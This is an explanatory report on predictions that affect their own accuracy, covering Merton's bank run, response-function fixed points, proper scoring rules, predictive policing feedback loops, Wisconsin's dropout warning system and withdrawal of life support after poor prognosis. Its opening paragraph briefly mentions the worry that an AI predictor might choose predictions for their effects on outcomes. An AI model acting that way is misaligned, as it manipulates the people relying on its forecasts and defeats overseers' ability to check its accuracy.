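# Predictions that cause their own accuracy, from medical prognosis to AI oracles

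## How a prediction can make itself true

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes more likely to come true because somebody makes it or acts on it. The most serious cases are in medicine. A doctor predicts that an unconscious patient will die, the hospital team withdraws life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies, possibly from the withdrawal rather than the illness. Economists and sociologists have argued about such predictions for almost a century. Computer scientists began studying them seriously around 2020, because software now produces many of the forecasts that people act on. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a system built only to predict might learn to choose its predictions based on their effects.

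The textbook example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described one at the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and one Wednesday local workers queue to withdraw their savings. The bank cannot pay everyone at once, so each person in the queue gives the next a reason to join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, calls the story a fictitious parable, but Merton had in mind the hundreds of real American banks that collapsed in the 1930s.

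Merton, who coined the phrase, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that calls forth new behaviour, which then makes the false belief true. It mattered to him that the belief starts out false. In his example, a rumour of insolvency closes a bank that would otherwise have survived for years, yet whoever started the rumour can point to the closed doors as proof of having been right all along. Merton called this "a reign of error". His main subject was race. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, thousands of the excluded workers then took work from employers whose staff had walked out, and the unionists counted this as confirmation. Merton had some evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since strikebreaking by Black workers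 had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had begun to admit them.

His definition fits rumours better than probabilistic forecasts. If an analyst gives a bank a 70% chance of failing, that forecast isn't plainly false when it is made. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) redefined the idea in terms of probabilities, using an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Smith now needs all ten coins, so Jones's chance rises to 1,023 in 1,024. Under older philosophical definitions, a prediction was self-fulfilling only if announcing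 it guaranteed the outcome, which would exclude this case because Smith might still win. Kopec requires only that the announcement change the probability.

In this report, a *self-fulfilling prediction* is one that is more likely to come true because someone makes it or acts on it, and a *self-defeating prediction* is one that is less likely to come true for the same reason. Merton mentioned self-defeating predictions in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy", but put them aside. The usual example comes from the philosopher Roger Buck, and Harel (2026) returns to it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut doesn't happen.

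A *performative prediction* changes the probabilities of the outcomes it is about, which can make the prediction more or less accurate. The term also names the branch of machine learning that studies such predictions. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of that branch by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives an everyday example of each direction. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road less likely to be empty. Merton gave the return of Halley's comet as an example of a prediction that has neither effect, because the comet's orbit does not depend on what astronomers publish.

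Harel thinks definitions like Kopec's are too broad. Suppose a scholar forecasts how many papers certain open journals will carry next year, and the forecast would otherwise be one too high. If the scholar publishes the forecast in one of those journals, that extra paper makes it come true, even though nobody has believed it or reacted to it. Harel would limit the concept to cases where people come to believe a prediction and change what they do. That restriction is sensible for studying human reactions to theories. But what matters to a patient or a depositor is whether the forecast changed the chance of harm, and the broad definition includes changes by any route.

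### The response function and its fixed points

A forecaster announces a probability p, and the actual probability of the event after the announcement is f(p). The function f is the *response function*. For the comet, f is flat because the actual probability is the same whatever p an astronomer announces.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, wrote down a response function for a bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to take their money out. The formula is a toy, chosen for its shape:

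f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

If p = 0.5, the three brackets are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4, which multiply to 0.016. One and a half times that is 0.024, so f(0.5) = 0.476. When the newspaper announces a 50% chance, the announcement makes the actual chance 47.6%, so the prediction is slightly wrong.

At p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f(p) = p. Each of these is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is correct once the forecaster has announced it. Oesterheld and colleagues also call a fixed point "self-fulfilling", but the two ideas are different. An astronomer who announces the exact chance of a comet's return has found a fixed point, even though the announcement has no effect on the comet. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling without being exactly right. If the chance of a run would have been 10% with no forecast, announcing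 70% raises it to 71.8%, so the forecast greatly increases the chance but is still slightly too low.

The newspaper could try to correct its prediction by printing in each new edition the probability that the last edition produced. The table shows two newspapers that do this, one starting at 0.5 and the other at 0.7.

| Corrections so far | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
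| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

One paper's forecast falls towards 0.1 and the other's rises towards 0.9. Neither settles at 0.6, although both started closer to it than to 0.1 or 0.9, because f is too steep there. A forecast one percentage point away from 0.6 in one edition is about 1.2 points away in the next, so forecasts near 0.6 move away from it. Near 0.1, a gap of one point shrinks to about 0.4 points, and near 0.9 to about 0.6, so forecasts near either value move towards it.

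The newspaper therefore has three forecasts available, each of which would be correct if announced. The bank very probably survives if the newspaper announces one of them, and very probably fails if it announces another. The bank's books can't determine which forecast is correct, because that depends on which one the newspaper announces. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the probability that the last one produced, the first forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. A forecaster who can choose freely may prefer one fixed point to another, depending on how someone rewards its accuracy.

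The slope of f depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast of withdrawals brings withdrawals and f slopes upward. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so f slopes downward.

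### Whether a public forecast can be right at all

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. A forecast published with enough authority sets off economic activity that changes the thing being forecast. Allowing for this reaction does not obviously help, because the public then reacts to the adjusted forecast, the forecaster has to adjust it again, and so on without end.

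In two papers published in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied predictions of market prices, and Herbert Simon studied predictions of elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome because the forecaster keeps them secret. Both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

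For a single event, a drawing is enough for the proof. In a square, the announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the actual probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The function f is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge, the forecast is 0 and the actual probability cannot be less than 0, so the line starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecast is 1 and the actual probability cannot be more than 1, so the line ends on or below the diagonal. Because the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and wherever it does, f(p) = p. The newspaper's curve starts at 0.081, ends at 0.946, and crosses the diagonal three times.

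With more than two possible outcomes, the drawing no longer works, so the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, instead. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem of Stefan Banach to give a condition under which there is only one fixed point. If shifting the forecast by ten points never shifts the actual probability by more than, say, nine, then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to it from any start. The bank run example doesn't meet this condition because f is too steep around 0.6.

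The proof fails if f has a jump. Suppose commuters check a forecast each morning and avoid the main road whenever the announced chance of a jam is 50% or more. The chance of a jam is 80% if they use the road and 20% if they avoid it. Any forecast below 50% therefore leads to a chance of 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to 20%. The graph of f jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast is correct. Any widely shared rule of the form "act once the risk reaches 50%" can put a jump in f.

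A forecaster can partly get round this problem by randomising. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the requirement of continuity in this way and shows that efficient algorithms can find forecasts that match outcomes on average. On the commuters' road, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to announce 49% or 50%. Jams would then occur on about half of mornings, within a percentage point of the average forecast. But the figure announced on any given morning would still be wrong by about thirty points, which falls well short of what Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon meant by a correct prediction.

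The forecaster has to solve for a fixed point, where the announced chance equals the actual chance, before publishing anything. Suppose that announcing a chance p makes the actual chance f(p) = 1 − p. If the forecaster announces 0.8, the actual chance is 0.2, and if the forecaster then corrects the announcement to 0.2, the actual chance becomes 0.8. The corrections alternate forever, but 0.5 is a fixed point, so a forecaster who starts by announcing 0.5 is right immediately. Readers, including Buck, have also misunderstood the 1954 result as a claim that the forecaster's successive corrections eventually catch up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani answered Buck in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), calling the mistake a tempting one.

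Palacio-Vera points out that finding a correct forecast requires knowing the whole of f, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has its own correct forecast, so one may exist that nobody can ever find. However, he also shows that a correct public prediction can be possible even when a correct private one is not, if everyone is a tracker and fully trusts the forecaster.

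Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy trading under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. More than four decades later, Harel concluded that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. The 1954 proofs refute Morgenstern's blanket pessimism by showing that an accurate announcement exists under certain conditions. But they give no reason to expect that the forecaster will find it, or that the event it helps to bring about will be welcome.

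### Measuring whether a forecast is good

People generally use four standard tools to judge forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten banks a 20% chance of a run and each of ten other banks a 70% chance. Two banks in the first group and seven in the second then suffer runs.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 2 in 10 is 20% and 7 in 10 is 70%. But nine of the twenty banks suffered runs, so a forecaster who gave every bank 45% would also be calibrated, without helping depositors tell one bank from another.

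*Discrimination* is the ability to tell banks that will suffer a run from those that won't. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). If every bank that suffered a run is paired with every bank that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the bank with the run had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The forecaster ranks 56 of the 9 × 11 = 99 pairs correctly and 6 wrongly, and ties on 37, so the AUC is (56 + 18.5) / 99, or about 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5, which is also the lazy forecaster's score. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so changing 20% and 70% to 1% and 2% would leave it at 0.75 but make the calibration terrible.

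A *proper scoring rule* scores predictions so that reporting the honest probability gives the highest average score. One example is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a run is 70% and the forecaster reports 0.7 for a run and 0.3 for no run, so the squares add up to 0.58. The score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if the run happens and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it does not. The average, weighted by the true chances, is 0.58. A forecaster who exaggerates and reports 0.9 averages 0.50, as does one who hedges and reports 0.5. Honest reporting scores best here provided the true chance stays at 70% whatever the forecaster reports, but a performative prediction changes that chance.

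A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under a different prediction or treatment. Suppose each of a hundred banks has a 10% chance of a run if newspapers publish no forecast. A newspaper reports a 90% chance for every bank, depositors react, and the actual chance rises to 90%. About ninety banks suffer runs instead of about ten, so the forecasts cause roughly eighty additional runs. An audit would find the newspaper very well calibrated, since about ninety of its hundred forecasts of 90% were followed by runs. The record would not show that only about ten banks would have had runs without the forecasts, because that outcome was never observed.

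## Telling a self-fulfilling prediction from a correct one

The newspaper in the last example caused most of the bank runs it predicted. But a depositor at one of those banks cannot find out whether the forecast caused the run there.

A prediction meets the causal test for being self-fulfilling if it came true and would have been less likely to come true had nobody made it or acted on it. Anyone can check the first condition by waiting, but the second depends on a counterfactual outcome, which nobody observes. A longer record of correct predictions doesn't help, because the counterfactual outcome is missing for each one. Perdomo shows mathematically that a system can shape the outcomes it predicts and still pass any number of statistical tests that compare its predictions with those outcomes. Someone looking only at the data would take it for an excellent predictor that has no influence on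 the outcomes.

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) describe three imaginary police captains whose city has software that predicts where crime will be high. A bug has made its predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they make extra arrests, so after a month the predictions look good. Another uses the predictions only to share out the hardest shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area, and notices that the predictions are useless. The third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Police then record little crime there, so the predictions look wrong. The predictions were equally worthless in all three cases, and the results differed only because the captains used them differently.

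A record of outcomes can therefore hide which of four things happened:

| What the prediction did | Did it come true? | What would have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the event | Yes | The event would have been less likely |
| Changed only the record | Yes, according to the record | The same events, but fewer of them in the record |
| Nothing: it was right anyway | Yes | The event would have been just as likely |
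| Averted what it foretold | No | The event would have been more likely |

### Changed events: teachers' expectations

The best-known experiment on self-fulfilling predictions took place in an American elementary school that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson called Oak School. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they describe giving all the children a nonverbal intelligence test and telling the teachers that it could predict which children were about to "bloom" intellectually. They picked about 20% of the children at random and named them to their teachers as the bloomers. When the children retook the test eight months later, the supposed bloomers across the school had gained significantly more IQ points than the others.

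Because Rosenthal and Jacobson chose the names at random, the other children's scores show roughly how the bloomers would have scored without the prediction. The difference between the groups is evidence that the prediction changed the bloomers' scores, although it doesn't show which children would have improved anyway. The proposed explanation is that teachers treated the bloomers differently, for example in the work they set and the feedback they gave.

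In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed decades of later research and concluded that self-fulfilling effects do occur in classrooms but are typically small. They also thought that teachers' expectations come true mainly because they are accurate. At Oak School the expectations had nothing to do with the children's abilities, but an ordinary teacher has seen a child's work before forming a view. If that teacher expects a child to do well and the child does, the most likely explanation is that the teacher judged the child's ability correctly, though the expectation may have helped a little.

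Some other predictions could plausibly cause their own accuracy, but the comparison needed to show it is harder to make. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, consider a defendant whom a court imprisons because software gives a high risk of reoffending. If prison then leads the defendant to commit crimes, the prediction comes true because the court acted on it. But a high default rate among borrowers with expensive loans, or a high reoffending rate among former prisoners, doesn't show that the interest rate or prison was the cause, because the bank and the court chose people who already seemed risky.

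### Changed records: predictive policing

Since 2011, many American cities have bought software that predicts where and when crime will be high. If police respond by sending more patrols to an area, they will probably record more crime there, even if the amount of crime hasn't risen. The prediction then seems to have come true, but it may have changed only how much crime police recorded.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated policing guided by PredPol, a system that the Los Angeles police and others were using. They applied its algorithm to past records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and used public health data to build a synthetic population of likely drug users for comparison. As the simulated police found more incidents where they patrolled, the predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug crime, and the software kept sending officers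 back to the same neighbourhoods.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to explain how these loops arise. Each day, one officer draws a ball from an urn to decide which of two areas to visit, then puts it back. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. An area can gain balls only on days when the officer visits it, and the more balls it has, the more visits it gets.

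Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. Instead, B's share of the balls grows towards 100%, so almost every patrol eventually goes there. The model ranks the areas correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, and nobody can tell from the records that the areas are equal.

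Ensign and colleagues then ran the model on Lum and Isaac's data. The Oakland area with the most past incidents started with 609 balls, and the area with the second most started with 379. Estimated drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. In the simulations it ended up with all of them. Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because those reports arrive regardless of where the officer is. If they carry half the weight in the data, the model's equations give the first area about 60% of patrols, which is still too high.

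A correction also follows from the model. If police spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another with the same crime rate, they will find nine times as many crimes in the first. Discarding a random 90% of the crimes they find in the first area, and 10% of those in the second, makes the two counts equal on average. With this rule, the simulated patrols settled near the correct shares.

These simulations show that patrols can produce false confirmation, but not how often this happened in any real city. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate and that patrols don't deter anyone. If patrols do deter offenders, a forecast of high crime could be self-fulfilling when measured by arrests, even as the added patrols reduce the crime it predicted.

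A prediction that changes only the record may count as self-fulfilling, depending on what it predicted. Patrols alone can fulfil "police will make more arrests here", but not "people will commit more burglaries here". King and Mertens make the same distinction for a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed. The teacher might set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or just mark the pupil's essays generously. King and Mertens call the prediction self-fulfilling in both cases, provided that "success" means getting good marks. Jussim, whom they cite, uses the term only if the pupil actually does better, and calls generous marking a perceptual bias. His usage is safer when the records matter only as evidence about the pupil or the neighbourhood.

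### Right anyway, or averted: a school warning system

People often make predictions in the hope of proving them wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a woman who learns from a genetic test that she has a high risk of breast cancer. She has both breasts removed and doesn't develop the disease. In a table of forecasts and outcomes, her case looks the same as a false alarm.

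Wisconsin's education department had a similar aim for its Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled the risk of late or no graduation as low, moderate or high. The department recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first, so a high-risk label was supposed to be a self-defeating prediction.

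Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, so the system ranked pupils fairly well. But we can't tell from these figures whether the labels helped, harmed or did nothing. Pupils labelled high-risk might have graduated less often because they really were at higher risk, or because teachers gave up on them. The labels might also have kept many pupils from dropping out.

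To find out, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the system's cutoff between high-risk and moderate-risk labels, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The system calculated a range of about three percentage points on either side of each pupil's estimated chance of graduating. Pupils got a high-risk label if the top of their range was below 78.5% and a moderate-risk label if the range included 78.5%. A pupil whose range ended at 78.4% was therefore high-risk and one whose range ended at 78.6% was moderate-risk, although the two were otherwise nearly identical. The moderate-risk pupils just above the cutoff show roughly what would have happened to the high-risk pupils just below it if they had received the milder label.

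Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one, using the same method, was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have done nothing. But the study also can't rule out a gain of five or even ten points, which would be valuable in a state where about 90% of pupils already graduate on time. The study is more informative about harm. If the high-risk label discouraged pupils near the cutoff, it probably lowered their graduation rate by no more than about two points.

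The most likely explanation is that the predictions would largely have been right anyway. Facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income, predicted dropout almost as well as the full system did, and those facts didn't depend on any pupil's label. The schools may also have lacked effective ways to help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what the schools did.

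The scores were also consistently too pessimistic. Among White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35%, around 80% graduated on time. Either a very successful warning or a badly calibrated model could produce this pattern, but an effect of about five points is far too small to explain a 45-point gap. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff, so the labels could have helped pupils with lower scores more, but poor calibration is probably the main reason for the gap.

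### Where the philosophers disagree

Buck's *Reflexive Predictions* (1963) discusses these problems and calls predictions that affect their own accuracy "reflexive." *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (Grünbaum, 1963) credits Buck with noticing that anyone who calls a prediction reflexive is tacitly comparing "normal" conditions with the conditions that the prediction disturbed. The causal test needs the same comparison, so its result can depend on which conditions are treated as normal. The Wisconsin study compares one label with another, so it can't show how pupils would have done if the state had never built the system.

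Buck thought that a prediction could be reflexive only if somebody made it known to others. George Romanos argued against this in 1973, as do King and Mertens, who define a self-fulfilling prophecy, at its simplest, as a prediction "with its outcome realized due to how it was employed". A police captain who moves patrols because of a forecast has employed it, even without telling anyone about it. A shopping website also employs a prediction when it automatically advertises a product to someone it predicts will buy it. Harel's requirement that people believe the prediction would exclude the website, since the software acts on the prediction without anyone believing it.

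A bigger disagreement is whether the prediction must be false at first, as Merton's definition requires. King and Mertens say it need not be. Suppose a teacher predicts that a pupil will succeed and sets harder work, and the pupil succeeds because of it. If the pupil would otherwise have failed, King and Mertens call the prediction "transformative", which matches Kopec's strongly reflexive prediction. If the pupil would have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway, they call it "operative", and still count it as self-fulfilling because it brought about the success. They exclude cases where the pupil is so talented that the teacher's help or generosity made no difference.

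Under the causal test, an operative prediction is merely correct unless the harder work raised the pupil's chance of success. Mertens objects that people often can't tell afterwards whether a prediction was self-fulfilling or just correct, for example when doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect to die. She therefore thinks the term "self-fulfilling" shouldn't be reserved for predictions that changed the outcome. Her argument is a good reason not to treat such a death as evidence that the prognosis was right. It is a weaker reason to widen the definition, because whether the prediction changed the outcome is still a meaningful question, and the most important one for the patient, even when people can't answer it.

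Scholars also disagree about whether the people involved must be unaware of what they are doing. Michael Biggs, who wrote the 2009 handbook chapter on self-fulfilling prophecies, requires at least some of them to misunderstand how their belief helped to produce the outcome. King and Mertens regard this as typical but not essential. At Oak School, the researchers intended the effect and the teachers didn't know about it. Doctors who withdraw life support know that the patient will probably die as a result, even though death is not their aim. However, King and Mertens don't count a statement as a prediction if everyone involved treats it purely as a way of bringing about what it describes.

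A self-fulfilling prediction doesn't have to be harmful. Mertens counts the placebo effect as one. A patient feels better after taking a sugar pill because someone has said it will work.

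## Withdrawal of life support after a poor prognosis

Hospital deaths after severe brain injury often follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. *Burying our mistakes* (2020), an article on the ethics of uncertain prognoses, puts the share at up to 70%, and *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports 71% for head injuries at two Dutch trauma centres. Doctors usually stop the ventilator or other life-sustaining therapy because they expect the patient to die anyway or to survive with devastating brain damage. Some of these expectations are wrong, but nobody can tell which ones after the patients have died.

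### How the mistake disappears

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the process with an imaginary patient called Hans, who is 62 and has a cardiac arrest. A medical team restarts his heart, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage. The doctors and his family agree to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. His record now contains a test that predicted a poor outcome, followed by a poor outcome. The record would look the same even if he would have woken up a week later with continued treatment.

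Suppose a test indicates that 100 comatose patients have no prospect of a good recovery. With continued treatment, 90 of them would die or remain severely disabled, and ten would recover well, so treating everyone would show that the test was wrong about ten patients. If doctors instead withdraw life support from all 100, all of them die, and the test appears to have been right every time. Doctors then have more reason to trust it, so they may withdraw support from the next patients sooner, or with less other evidence.

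Mistakes in the other direction are easy to see, because treatment continues after a reassuring test, and the doctors and family see it if the patient then dies or never regains consciousness. Mertens and colleagues think this difference pushes doctors towards pessimism, since each case of false optimism is distressing and gives them a reason to be gloomier next time, while false pessimism goes unnoticed. As an exception, they mention that patients sometimes recover when treatment continues despite a poor prognosis, which makes the doctors involved much more careful about withdrawal, at least for a while.

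A death after withdrawal of life support isn't evidence that the prognosis was right. Mertens and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should hesitate to state a precise error rate for any prognostic test if doctors withdrew support from some of the patients because of its result.

A new test can seem accurate because it repeats the errors of an older one. Suppose researchers are studying a new test and keep its results from the treating doctors, who rely on an older test. The older test wrongly predicts that a patient won't recover, so the doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. The researchers will then count the new test as right if it made the same mistake and wrong if it correctly predicted recovery. Often the doctors also know the new test's results, and can make its predictions come true by acting on them. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73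 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors.

One widely used test stimulates a nerve in each arm and checks whether the signal reaches the surface of the brain. Most studies report that very few patients recovered after failing it, but Mertens and colleagues cite a study that adjusted statistically for withdrawal of life support and found a false positive rate of 7.7%.

The most direct way to check a test that predicts a poor outcome would be to keep treating every patient who gets that result. But if the test is right, this would leave many patients in the condition they and their families most wanted to avoid, so doctors are reluctant to do it for research. Researchers have had to look for indirect evidence instead.

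### Brain haemorrhage

An intracerebral haemorrhage is a severe form of stroke in which a blood vessel bleeds into the brain. Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied 87 patients, of whom 30 died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When Becker added withdrawal to a statistical model of who died, the medical facts in the model no longer helped predict the outcome.

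That result is weak evidence by itself. Withdrawing support after a severe brain injury almost always leads to death, so withdrawal would predict death better than any scan even if doctors only withdrew support from patients who were certain to die. Becker's other findings are more informative. Nine of the 27 patients with the largest haemorrhages and the deepest comas survived. When Becker showed neurologists and neurosurgeons cases without the outcomes, their predictions tended to be too pessimistic.

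Hospitals often use a scale called the ICH Score to grade these haemorrhages. A patient gets points for a large volume of blood, a deep coma, bleeding in certain parts of the brain, and being 80 or older. Among the patients used to develop the score, 13% of those with one point died within 30 days, as did 26% of those with two, 72% of those with three and 97% of those with four. The score doesn't account for whether doctors limited treatment. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (2025) reports that the score's original publication cautioned against using it to predict outcomes.

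*Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2010) compared predictions from the ICH Score and two similar models with the outcomes of 487 patients. About 35% had an early do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. The order doesn't require doctors to withhold any other treatment, but patients who have one often receive less intensive care overall.

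| Deaths within 30 days | All patients | With an early order | Without an early order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 42.7% | 83.5% | 20.8% |
| Predicted by the ICH Score | 39.9% | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| Predicted by the Cincinnati model | 40.4% | 57.2% | 31.4% |
| Predicted by the ICH Grading Scale | 53.9% | 77.8% | 41.1% |

Across all patients, the first two models are within three percentage points of the truth. But the ICH Score is about 19 points too low for patients with an early order and about six points too high for those without one, and the two errors nearly cancel out. Doctors who intend to treat a patient fully will probably overstate the danger if they quote the score to the family.

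These figures don't prove that the orders caused deaths, because doctors may have written them for patients who were sicker in ways the models don't measure. A better test would be to see what happens when doctors avoid early limits on treatment.

*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients with reduced consciousness at five American hospitals. Their doctors planned no do-not-resuscitate order and no withdrawal of support for at least five days. The ICH Score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 22 patients (20.2%) did, a difference of almost 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7).

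The study had no control group, so it compared its patients with the predictions of a formula more than ten years old, and intensive care may have improved since. Morgenstern and colleagues also had to exclude 148 patients whose families or doctors chose a do-not-resuscitate order before the fifth day. Those patients were older than those included (73 on average, compared with 62) and more deeply unconscious, with a median of 5 rather than 7 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15.

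Morgenstern and colleagues reply that the ICH Score adjusts for severity, so they are comparing each patient's outcome with the risk for someone equally ill. However, the score gives the same points for ages 62 and 73, and for coma scores of 5 and 7, so it misses much of the difference between the patients they enrolled and the ones they left out. The true effect of avoiding early limits is probably smaller than 30 percentage points. In the 2010 study, the ICH Score overestimated mortality by only about six percentage points for patients without early orders, although those patients were less severely ill.

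*Gap Analysis Regarding Prognostication in Neurocritical Care* explains that researchers built some newer scores partly from patients whose doctors did not limit treatment early. This removes deaths that followed early limits, but also removes many of the sickest patients.

### Cardiac arrest

Doctors can ask experts to judge what would have happened to patients who died after a cardiac arrest if treatment had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), using records of 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation at one American medical centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, and nobody could be sure how they would have done with more treatment.

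Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of the 1,431 patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included these 564 because doctors might have withheld some treatments from them, such as dialysis, so the headline results are not only about withdrawal.

At least three experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case using the original scans and brain recordings. Each separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

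| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this chance | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% figure means that the most optimistic of three or four experts usually thought the chance of recovery was at least 1%. The median estimate was below 1%, so the figure doesn't mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The study is better evidence that experts disagree, since in almost half of the cases some put the chance below 1% and others put it at 1% or more.

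The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely to them. They had also learned to judge such cases in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so some of their pessimism may come from self-fulfilling predictions. The answer scale could also have raised their estimates, because five of the seven options were above 1%, and the researchers acknowledge that some experts may have felt they should use the whole scale. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and no expert gave any of them less than a 25% chance. The experts could therefore recognise patients who were likely to do well, but this doesn't show whether 3% of the patients they gave a 3% chance would have recovered.

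The timing of the withdrawals is worrying regardless of the estimates. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter came within 37 hours. But a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

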